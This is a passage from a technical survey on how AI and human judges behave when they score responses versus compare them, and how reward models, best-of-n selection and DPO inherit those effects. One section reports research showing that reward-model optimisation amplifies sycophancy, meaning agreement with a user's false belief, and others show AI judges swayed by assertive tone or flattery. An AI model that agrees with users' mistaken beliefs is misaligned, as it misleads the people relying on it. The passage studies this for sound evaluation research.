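A few studies have had the same people judge in more than one format. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to ordinary labeling. In that study, 47 business experts judged six language models' answers to 413 questions about European business decisions, with two experts assigned to each question. Each expert scored every answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, marked it against a checklist and ranked the six answers.

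The researchers compared the resulting orders using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. An expert's ranking and the order implied by the same expert's scores had a tau of 0.77. Rankings by two different experts had a tau of only 0.34. If ties are ignored, about 12% of pairs changed order when one expert switched from scoring to ranking, while 33% differed between two experts' rankings. The 33% is close to the 34% reversal rate among the Mechanical Turk workers. The tasks are very different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it supports the suspicion that much of that 34% came from using different people.

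Separate labeling sessions may produce a rate higher than 12%. The experts judged the same six answers in all three ways, which took about five hours per question, and they could have made their rankings fit scores they remembered. On the other hand, the scores covered five specific qualities, and an expert's overall preference might depend on something else. Arnal and colleagues don't report which kinds of answers did better when ranked, so we can't tell from their results whether ranking favored some kinds overall.

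Zhao and colleagues separated rating from comparison better, but their experts judged paintings. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting rated 150 works from 1 to 5 on five qualities, rested for two days, and then compared the same works in pairs. When the researchers converted the ratings into pairs, all five experts on a panel agreed on 28.7% of them, compared with 42.4% for direct comparisons. This may be partly because the experts used the rating scale differently, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65.

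Each specialist was also fairly consistent when shown a pair again, repeating their answer between 78% and 93% of the time. The study has nearly everything needed to test for reversals within a person, but the published analysis covers agreement between experts and doesn't count how often experts' ratings contradicted their own comparisons. Everyone also rated the paintings before comparing them, so a difference between the formats could partly reflect growing familiarity with the paintings.

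*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) tested ratings and pairwise comparisons on computer-generated gestures that accompany speech. Scores from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.44. Reliability between raters was 0.62 for ratings and 0.77 for comparisons. If those figures apply to the averaged scores, noise would limit the correlation to about 0.69 even if both methods measured the same thing. The observed correlation is lower than that, so the two methods may measure somewhat different things.

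In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), each crowd worker compared ten famous paintings in pairs, rated them with stars and scored each with any positive whole number. The workers then saw the three rankings their answers implied and picked the one that best reflected their preferences. The ranking from comparisons got 243 votes, about 40% if all of the roughly 600 workers voted, so it is hard to assume that comparisons reveal people's true preferences and the other formats distort them.

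No published study appears to have tested the same labelers for the classic reversal between choices and prices, and there is no settled way to ask labelers for a price. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for collecting the strength of preferences as well as their order, but leaves two possible methods to future work. One is to have people spend a fixed budget on responses, and the other is to infer strength from choices between lotteries.

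## Do AI judges give different verdicts when they score and when they compare?

AI judges often give different verdicts when they score and when they compare, but usually because one verdict is a tie. A judge that picks a winner when it sees two responses together often gives them the same score when it sees them separately, and equal scores don't contradict the choice. Strict reversals, where the judge picks one response but scores the other higher, appear to be much rarer. The best evidence for them comes from an experiment that gave the worse response a more confident tone, which helped it in comparisons but hardly at all in scores.

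### Giving the loser a more confident tone

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* whether features that should be irrelevant affect judges' comparisons more than their scores. They studied three such "distractor features": an assertive tone, wordy and complex language, and flattery. The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

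The researchers first recorded which of two responses each judge preferred, using questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational prompts. Another model then rewrote the losing response to add one of the features, under instructions not to change any facts or correct any errors. Finally, the judges evaluated the pair again. For comparisons, the researchers combined the judge's probabilities from both orders. For scores, they averaged the numbers from 1 to 7, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. The table shows how often the rewritten response became the winner:

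| Feature added to the losing response | When scoring | When comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordy, complex language | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattery | 9.7% | 34.9% |

These figures measure changes in the verdict, which are not necessarily mistakes. MT-Bench questions are open-ended, so a rewritten answer may sometimes deserve to win. Tripathi and colleagues do not report results for a neutral rewrite, which would show how many verdicts flip after any change in wording.

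Their next test used 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They told the judges to consider only the formatting, so each verdict could be marked right or wrong. When two responses followed every instruction and differed only in style, the correct verdict was a tie. The judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of these cases, but when they compared the two, they called a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though ties were allowed.

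That seems to favor scoring, but a judge that gave every response a 7 would have tied every time.

### More robust, or only less sensitive?

To find out, Tripathi and colleagues created responses that broke one, two or all three of the instructions, and made only these worse responses more assertive. A judge that failed to notice differences would do badly on this test. Before the change in tone, the two larger judges generally identified the better response whether they scored or compared, especially when the other response broke several instructions. After it, comparisons were much less accurate, mainly when the worse response broke only one or two instructions, but scores stayed about as accurate.

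Scoring was more robust here because the judges still noticed the missing formatting. An assertive tone apparently influenced them more when they compared responses than when they scored them. The researchers didn't count how often the judges picked different winners in the two formats, but the scores stayed stable while the comparisons became much less accurate, which suggests that this happened often. The test is narrow, though, because a missing paragraph is easy to detect and a seven-point scale is fine enough to reflect it.

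AI judges are worse at detecting subtle differences when they score responses than when they compare them. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports an attempt to shift which values a model's responses emphasized. Judges detected the shift when they compared responses, with win rates of 55% to 65%, but when they scored responses from 0 to 10, the strength of the steering explained less than 3% of the variation in scores.

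*PersEvalBench* (2026) had the same five judges both score and compare 403 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response made appropriate use of what the model knew about the user and the other didn't. Scores from 1 to 5 favored the right response in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%, so they favored the wrong one in about 1%. Comparisons were right 89.0% of the time. Breaking the ties at random would raise the scores' accuracy to about 81%, so the comparisons contained information that the scores lacked.

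Researchers disagree about whether AI judges should score responses or compare them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, argue that AI judges come closer to human judgment when they compare. They first tried adjusting the judges' scores to match the overall distribution of human scores. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points on one dataset but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on another, so the judges weren't just too generous or too strict. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) argues instead that pairwise comparison amplifies judges' biases. Both positions are plausible because seeing two responses together makes small differences easier to notice, whether or not they matter.

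Scoring and comparing can work about equally well for ordering a large set. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini judge 232 conference submissions from their abstracts. The rank correlation with human reviewers' scores was 0.422 for the model's scores and 0.410 for a ranking built from its comparisons. But 87 papers tied for the model's highest score, so its scores alone were not enough to pick the best 20.

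### What TrustJudge counts as a conflict

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured disagreement between the formats directly and proposed a way to reduce it. Let $S_x$ and $S_y$ be the scores of two responses, and let $C$ be 1 if the judge prefers $x$ in a comparison, −1 if it prefers $y$, and 0 if it calls a tie. A pair is in conflict when

$$\operatorname{sign}(S_x - S_y) \neq C$$

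where the sign is 1 if $x$ has the higher score, −1 if $y$ does, and 0 if the scores are equal. This definition includes strict reversals, but also every pair that ties under only one method. On about 10,800 pairs, the conflict rate was 23.32% for Llama-3.1-70B, 27.95% for GPT-4o and 36.65% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Training in reasoning didn't necessarily help. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a rate of 58.75%, about twice that of the ordinary version.

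Wang and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to coarse scores. In one of their examples, a judge gives a travel article a 62% chance of deserving a 3 and a 38% chance of deserving a 4, and the usual scoring method records a 3. An article that the judge was almost certain deserved a 3 would get the same score, even though the judge leans toward the first article.

TrustJudge preserves this difference in three steps. The judge scores the response on a finer scale, for example out of 100 instead of 5. The method then reads the probability of every possible score, not just the one the judge would output, and adjusts these probabilities so that they add up to 1. Finally, it calculates the average score they imply:

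$$S = \frac{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}{s'_{\max}-s'_{\min}} \sum_j s'_j\,P(s'_j \mid R)$$

Here $R$ is the response, $s'_j$ is a score on the finer scale, $P(s'_j \mid R)$ is its probability, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the limits of the original scale. The fraction shrinks the result to the width of the original scale without changing the order of the responses. Even on the five-point scale, averaging would give the travel article 3.38 instead of 3.

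With both averaging and a finer scoring scale, the conflict rate of the Llama-3.1-70B judge fell from 23.32% to 14.89%. Each change seems to have produced most of the reduction on its own. The rate was 17.08% with averaging alone and 17.94% with the finer scale alone.

TrustJudge also changes how comparisons work. The usual practice is to show each pair in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. Suppose that with A first, the judge gives A a 60% chance of being better, B 30% and a tie 10%. With B first, it gives A 35%, B 55% and a tie 10%. The winner changed, so the usual rule records a tie. TrustJudge adds the probabilities from both orders, which gives A 95 points, B 85 and a tie 20, so A wins.

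Wang and colleagues credit the finer scores with reducing conflicts between scores and comparisons. Pooling the two orders addresses contradictions among the comparisons, such as cycles. The share of five-response groups with a cycle or inconsistent ties fell from 15.22% to 4.40%.

### Lost information or different weights

The reduction of 8.43 points, just over a third of the conflicts, is the part most likely to come from lost information, meaning that the judge leaned toward one response but the five-point score didn't show it. Some of the improvement may be luck, because breaking tied scores at random would also match the comparison's winner half the time. This judge's finer scores were closer than its ordinary scores to a human-checked reference in only 52% to 55% of cases, depending on the scale, so they seem to add only a modest amount of information.

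More precise scores would not remove a real change in the judge's preferences, so any such change must be in the remaining 14.89%. That remainder also includes random variation and pairs for which only the comparison tied, so it is an upper limit on strict reversals with these scores. The actual rate could be much lower.

Another test by Wang and colleagues gives little support to the idea that conflicts arise mainly because judges weigh qualities differently when comparing than when scoring. They asked judges about factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, which should have prevented many conflicts if that were the main cause. Yet the Llama judge's average conflict rate was 52.20% with ordinary scores and 41.47% with TrustJudge. These results come from a different sample of 120 questions, possibly with more ties, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier rates.

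Finer scores aren't a neutral standard either, because the range of numbers affects them. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the responses, criteria and judge the same and changed only the scale. With all scores converted to a range from 0 to 100, 14.2% of GPT-5-mini's scores were more than 10 points away from its scores on a 0–5 scale. Ordinary variation between runs could explain some of that, but not the result on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, where 81.5% of scores moved that far on average. The judge probably treated 7, the highest whole number on that scale, as the top score, though it converts to only 80.

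### Unstable winners and close pairs

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good responses to each of 29 questions 50 times, and score each response 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own most common verdict on the same question. The two responses' average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can produce a winner when there is no real difference in quality.

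The score differences are small, but they probably aren't all noise. Given the variation Yagubyan found in single scores, two equally good responses would differ by about 0.1 points on average after 50 scores each, and the observed gaps are two to four times that. Both responses averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for the better one to score higher. Verdicts were also stable on 14 of the 29 questions, where only 2.9% differed from the most common one. A consistent winner may reflect a small difference that the scores compressed, but a winner that changes from run to run is weak evidence of any preference.

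Inconsistency on close pairs does little harm when the goal is to rank many responses. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain this with the Bradley-Terry model. If two responses' scores differ by 0.1, the better one should win about 52% of the time, so a loss is only weak evidence that the judge made a mistake. If they differ by 3, the better one should win about 95% of the time, and a loss is strong evidence of a mistake.

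Researchers tested six small models on 200 school texts and 200 student essays that humans had already judged. When they swapped the order of two school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the farthest quarter. Across both datasets, a judge's consistency on far pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how well it recovered the human ranking, compared with 0.25 for close pairs. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on 22% of school-text pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings were almost equally accurate.

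This is less reassuring for best-of-n sampling. When a system picks the best of several good responses, the verdicts on the close pairs at the top determine which one the user sees. Brocai and Becker also expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve.

### When balancing the order hides the problem

Showing a judge each pair of responses in both orders cancels out a preference for one position, but it can also make a judge that ignores the responses look neutral. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, compare such a judge to a student who always marks the first option without reading the question. If the examiner swaps the options on half the exams, the student picks each option half the time.

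In one experiment, nine models answered 18 dilemmas with no right answer. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 trials with the options in one order and in all 20 with the options swapped, so on average it chose each option half the time. Through a subscription command-line tool, it mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 61% of the dilemmas. That fell to 39% through the developer interface and 22% with reasoning turned on. These dilemmas were about values, so the rates may not apply to judging responses, but the averages can mislead in the same way. A tie that comes from a verdict changing with the order needs a different label from a tie the judge declared.

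*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that swapping the order of the two options reversed 55.4% of verdicts among AI judges from four older families of open models. Noise alone can't explain this, because two independent verdicts would differ at most half the time if order had no effect. The direction of the effect also varies. When GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict in Brocai and Becker's experiment, it favored whichever text came first 97% of the time for school texts but only 3% of the time for student essays.

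The order in which responses appear still affected judges in late 2026. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous responses. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict in both orders for 89.4% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 87.6% and GPT-6 Luna for 78.5%. Ordinary variation accounts for some of the changes. When they ran a sample of pairs three times in both orders, the combined verdict stayed the same for 86.8% of pairs with Opus 5.5 and 80.7% with GPT-6 Luna. Han and Kim didn't collect scores, so their results can't show whether these judges reverse their verdicts between scoring and comparing.

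Comparisons can still rank whole AI systems more reliably than scores. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how reliable one judge's results could become with unlimited questions, on a scale where 1 means the choice of judge doesn't affect the ranking. For current judges, the limit was between 0.80 and 0.93 for scores, depending on the questions, and 0.986 for comparisons in a test of 11 systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so a test that doesn't balance the order could easily give the wrong winner.

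### Do the weights change?

The results in *PersEvalBench* also set an upper limit on how common strict reversals were among its judges. The judges chose the same response in both orders for 90.5% of pairs and were 89.0% accurate, which implies that they consistently chose the wrong response in about 6% of pairs. Scores favored the wrong response in about 1%. If these mistakes never overlapped, stable comparisons contradicted the scores in about 7% of pairs, and any overlap would lower that figure. Reversals could be more common on questions without a right answer.

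Counting reversals doesn't reveal their cause. *JudgeProfile* (2026) suggests a way to check whether a judge weighs attributes differently when it scores and when it compares, although the paper compared different judges, not different formats. It collected each judge's overall winner and its judgments about specific attributes of the responses. Two judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute judgments when they chose the same winner and 85.9% when they chose different winners. Judges that disagreed about the winner therefore seem to have assessed the attributes similarly but weighed them differently. A researcher could run the same analysis on one judge under both formats. If the winner changed but the attribute judgments didn't, the judge would probably have weighed the attributes differently.

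Nobody appears to have published that test, either on the judges of late 2026 or on older ones. For now, coarse scales, random variation and order effects better explain most disagreements between an AI judge's scores and its comparisons. The main exception is the formatting experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, in which an assertive tone shifted comparisons away from the correct answer while scores held steady. That looks like a preference reversal in the strict sense, but the evidence covers only one distractor feature and two open models from 2024.

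## Training a reward model on pairwise comparisons

A reward model trained on comparisons learns to predict which of two responses a judge will choose when shown both, so its scores reflect any effect the side-by-side format has on that choice.

### Where the loss comes from

The Bradley-Terry formula follows from an assumption about labelers' errors, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out. Each response has a fixed value $r$, but a labeler perceives that value plus a personal error $e$. The labeler chooses A over B when

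$$r(x,A)+e_A > r(x,B)+e_B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad e_B-e_A < r(x,A)-r(x,B)$$

Suppose that across labelers the difference $e_B-e_A$ follows the standard logistic distribution. The probability that this difference falls below $z$ is $\sigma(z)$, so labelers choose A with probability $\sigma(r(x,A)-r(x,B))$, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

To fit the scores, developers look for those that make the observed choices most probable. With $N$ independent comparisons, where $c_j$ is the chosen response and $d_j$ the rejected one, the probability of the whole dataset is a product. Taking its negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

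$$-\log\prod_{j=1}^{N}\sigma\big(r(x_j,c_j)-r(x_j,d_j)\big)=-\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x_j,c_j)-r(x_j,d_j)\big)$$

Each term of the sum is the pairwise loss from the start of this report.

To see what the fitted scores mean, suppose many people compare A and B, and a share $p$ of them choose A. If $d$ is the score difference, the average loss is $-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$. Its slope is $\sigma(d)-p$, so the loss is lowest when

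$$\sigma(d)=p, \quad\text{or}\quad d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The difference between the scores of A and B is the log odds of choosing A. If 71% of people choose A, the best-fitting difference is 0.9. The difference therefore measures how often these people chose A when asked this question in this layout. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against treating such a score as a neutral human preference, because it also depends on who judged which pairs and on the loss function.

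Pairwise comparisons depend only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that the constant doesn't change the ideal trained model either. But because the constant can differ between prompts, scores for different prompts can't be compared directly. If a condolence letter scores 3 and an explanation of why the sky is blue scores 1, the letter isn't necessarily the better response.

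Nobody observes $p$ for most pairs. Sun and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 language models, whereas a response in a typical preference dataset appears in only one comparison. The reward model has to infer a response's score from features it shares with other responses. If the format makes judges care more about some feature, the reward model will apply that extra weight to responses nobody has judged.

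### Random error shrinks scores, but a shift changes them

People have limited attention and spend it unevenly. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents this by writing the log odds of choosing A as

$$\ell_{AB}=\eta_{AB}+k_{AB}\,(R^*_A-R^*_B)$$

where $R^*$ is the value people would assign after careful thought, $k_{AB}$ is how much of the difference they detect, and $\eta_{AB}$ is a tendency to choose A for other reasons, such as its position or familiar layout.

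If $k$ is the same for every pair and $\eta$ is zero, the fitted scores are $r=kR^*$. Suppose A is truly two points better than B. With $k=1$, people choose A 88% of the time. With $k=0.5$, they choose it 73% of the time and the fitted difference falls to one point. The order is still correct, so best-of-n makes the same selections, but halving $k$ roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which response is better.

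A systematic tendency does more damage. If each response gets a bonus $b$ that depends on its format, the fitted scores become $r=kR^*+b$, and the reward model treats the bonus as value. Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the estimate of this sum more precise. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate value, attention and bonus without further assumptions, however the developer analyzes them. The bonus would also break the assumption in Sun and colleagues' derivation that labelers' errors are centered on zero.

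An even split is also ambiguous, because the responses may be equally good or the difference may be hard to see. Xing illustrates this with an existing dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. For the same one-step difference, the fitted curves imply about 61% accuracy for the least sensitive person and 94% for the most sensitive. Response times helped distinguish close pairs from easy ones, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Judging angles is much simpler than judging text, but labeling platforms usually record response times already.

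### One pair of responses, two reward models

The following example uses invented weights. Response A scores 8 out of 10 on accuracy and 4 on polish, while response B scores 5 and 8. Suppose that people who see both responses give accuracy a weight of 0.7 and polish 0.3, and that people who rate one response at a time use 0.4 and 0.6:

$$\text{Comparing:}\quad A=0.7(8)+0.3(4)=6.8, \qquad B=0.7(5)+0.3(8)=5.9$$

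$$\text{Rating:}\quad A=0.4(8)+0.6(4)=5.6, \qquad B=0.4(5)+0.6(8)=6.8$$

If these values follow the Bradley-Terry model, A wins a comparison with probability $\sigma(0.9)$, or about 0.71. B gets the higher rating.

The 95% margin of error on the fitted difference of 0.9 is about 0.43 with 100 comparisons of this pair and about 0.04 with 10,000. The extra data make the developer more certain that A should score higher, but they don't bring the fitted difference any closer to the rating difference of −1.2.

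Moving from rating to comparing adds 0.3 × (accuracy − polish) to each response's value, which raises A by 1.2 and lowers B by 0.9. Because this change is fixed for each response, Bradley-Terry scores can represent it exactly, and no test of how well the model fits the comparisons would detect it.

Bansal and colleagues mention a case like this one in their abstract, but real judges can also shift in the opposite direction. The AI judges tested by Tripathi and colleagues did so when an assertive tone swayed their comparisons.

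### Why optimization widens the gap

Now suppose the system can choose from five responses, and that each reward model has learned its judges' weights exactly:

| Response | Accuracy | Polish | Score learned from comparisons | Score learned from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| E | 4 | 10 | 5.8 | 7.6 |

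The reward model trained on comparisons selects C, and the one trained on ratings selects E. Their choices differ by six points in accuracy, up from three when only A and B were available. Both models rank D, the balanced response, second.

The responses in the table were chosen to show the gap growing, but it also grows with the number of candidates when responses are drawn at random. If accuracy and polish are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point, the two selections differ on average by 0.38 points in accuracy and 0.45 in polish with four candidates, and by 0.85 and 1.03 with 64. These gaps would nearly double if accurate responses tended to be less polished (a correlation of −0.5). In any single pool, the gap disappears if the same response scores highest under both sets of weights, as D would if the pool held only A, B and D.

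Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for how best-of-n changes any property $g$ of the output, such as its polish:

$$\mathbb{E}_n[g]-\mathbb{E}_1[g]=n\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\,U^{\,n-1}\big)$$

The left side is the difference between the average of $g$ among selected responses and its average among ordinary ones. $U$ is the share of ordinary responses that score no higher than a given response, and $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. With four candidates, $U^3$ is 0.97 for a response at the 99th percentile and 0.125 for a median response. With 64 candidates, the corresponding values of $U^{63}$ are 0.53 and nearly zero. As $n$ grows, the result depends increasingly on which properties are common among the very highest scorers.

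Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the ideal trained model is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Imagine that A and B are the only possible responses and start out equally likely. With $\beta=1$, the trained model gives A 71% of the time if the rewards came from comparisons and 23% if they came from ratings. With half the penalty, the figures are 86% and 8%.

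Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The experiment supports the amplification account but doesn't show that the comparison format caused the bias.

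They also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward. It works if developers can detect agreement reliably and know they don't want more of it. A reversal between formats is harder to correct, because developers can't tell from the data whether 0.7 or 0.4 is the right weight for accuracy.

### When Bradley-Terry scores get the order right

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that minimizing the loss recovers every choice probability, given enough data, if a single set of scores can reproduce those probabilities and the reward model is flexible enough to represent it. The learned scores then rank the majority's choice higher in every pair. If no set of scores can reproduce the probabilities, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the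 data.

Developers can guarantee that the reward model fits the comparisons by drawing winners and losers independently, for example by using one model to generate good responses and another to generate bad ones. The learned score is then $\log(p_+/p_-)$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of drawing the response as a winner and as a loser. But this score measures how the two sources differ, which may have little to do with what a judge would prefer.

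Sun and colleagues argue that selecting good responses doesn't require a full Bradley-Terry fit. The reward model only has to rank the responses correctly, because changing the scores without changing their order leaves the same response on top. An ordinary classifier can also meet this requirement. The argument is strongest for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking, whereas reinforcement learning with a drift penalty also depends on how far apart the scores are.

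Uneven attention can even put the scores in the wrong order. In an example by Xing, X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, and most people choose correctly in each pair, but the difference between Y and Z is much easier to see. In one version, X beats Y 60% of the time, X beats Z 60% of the time, and Y beats Z 88% of the time. If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for X, 1.11 for Y and 0 for Z. Y scores higher than X, even though X usually beats Y, because Y beats Z much more often than X does.

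This kind of failure can be detected in the data, because the log odds around any loop must add up to zero if scores fit perfectly. Here, going from X to Y to Z and back to X gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Xing applied a test based on this idea to 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 language models. Giving each model a single score left 4.2% of the total variation in log odds unexplained, more than the 2.5% expected from sampling noise. The mismatch is statistically clear but small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The test also compares whole language models across many users and prompts, and pooling these could have caused the mismatch.

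If the pairwise format adds a fixed bonus to each response's score, the differences between these bonuses add up to zero around any loop of comparisons, so checking loops for consistency doesn't detect the bonuses. A good fit and consistent choices therefore don't show that ratings would put the responses in the same order.

### Models that allow cycles

Some researchers drop the single score altogether. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two responses and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. It can represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Since a cycle has no best response, they look for a policy (a rule for how often to give each response) that no other policy beats more than half the time:

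$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, a game theory solution where neither player can gain by changing strategy. In a balanced three-way cycle, it chooses each response a third of the time, like a good strategy in rock-paper-scissors.

A preference model can represent cyclic preferences, which a single score would hide. A population can have such preferences even if each person's are consistent. Munos and colleagues also argue that a preference model depends less than a reward model on which responses were in the training data.

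But the preference model still learns only from people's choices between two responses. In the invented example, it would learn that A beats B 71% of the time, so the equilibrium between the two is always to give A. If the developer trained it on pairs derived from ratings instead, it would favor B. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) starts from a preference function that the learner can query, so it also takes the preferences as given.

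A cycle is a conflict among answers to the same question, and it needs at least three responses. A preference reversal can occur with only two, and is a conflict between answers to different questions. In experiments by Tversky and colleagues, only a tenth of the standard reversals involved circular choices, so a model that allowed for cycles would have left most reversals unexplained.

### Direct preference optimization

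Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the ideal trained model and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is difficult to calculate, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Substituting this reward into the pairwise loss gives

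$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Minimizing this loss makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues note that the procedure is equivalent to fitting a Bradley-Terry model with the reward written in this form.

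Any shift caused by the format therefore directly affects the language model that DPO trains. Suppose A and B start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.5. If DPO fits the comparisons exactly, A becomes about six times as likely as B. If it instead fits pairs that favor B by the rating difference of 1.2, B becomes about 11 times as likely as A.

### Wrong assumptions about what people compare

Developers also have to make an assumption about what people are comparing. In robotics and games, labelers often watch two short clips of behavior. Developers usually assume that labelers prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the total reward earned during the clip.

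Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where it seems wrong to assume that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return. In one clip, a car speeds toward a wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The first clip has the higher partial return because the only penalty so far is for the scrape, but most people would presumably prefer the second. They propose that people instead judge clips by regret, or how far the behavior falls short of the best possible decisions. In their experiments with a simple driving game, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did and led to better-performing policies. They also prove that when partial return is used to model preferences, even unlimited data can fail to identify the right reward.

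A wrong assumption about how people judge behavior isn't always harmful. If people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by partial return, the model learns how much worse each action is than the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that using this as a reward preserves the best behavior if the estimate is exact, since the best action always scores zero. Estimation errors can spoil the result when the task contains loops, because the system may keep repeating a loop whose estimated reward is wrongly positive.

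The wording of a comparison can affect people's choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three wordings, each on a separate group. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved answers slightly but statistically significantly toward partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect on how well regret predicted the choices. Both alternative wordings more often produced reward functions that led to near-optimal behavior when the learning method assumed the matching preference model, which was partial return for the first and regret for the second. Each group had only nine people, so this is modest evidence.

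Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears for language models that receive feedback on single responses. It could matter more when labelers judge part of a long conversation or an unfinished task, because the assistant may have made good decisions that haven't produced much yet.

### The case for comparisons

Comparisons don't require labelers to share a scale, and both Pukdee and colleagues and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) describe them as easier to collect than absolute scores. If a lenient labeler would rate A 5.6 and B 6.8, and a strict labeler would rate each two points lower, both would still prefer B when comparing the two. But if the lenient labeler rates only A and the strict one rates only B, A gets 5.6 and B gets 4.8, which reverses the order. Comparisons remove the effect of strictness,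 but not disagreements about how much accuracy matters.

Training on comparisons also makes sense because best-of-n uses the reward model to choose one response from several. But the user usually sees only the chosen response. An omission that a judge notices only side by side still matters to that user, while a more confident tone doesn't help someone who needs a correct answer. The case for comparisons is therefore strongest where seeing an alternative helps judges notice real errors and omissions.

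## Training a reward model on ratings

A reward model trained on ratings learns to predict the number people would give a response. Its scores can therefore show how good a response is, as well as whether it is better than another. But developers have to make assumptions about what the numbers mean, and people don't all use them the same way.

### Four ways to learn from a score

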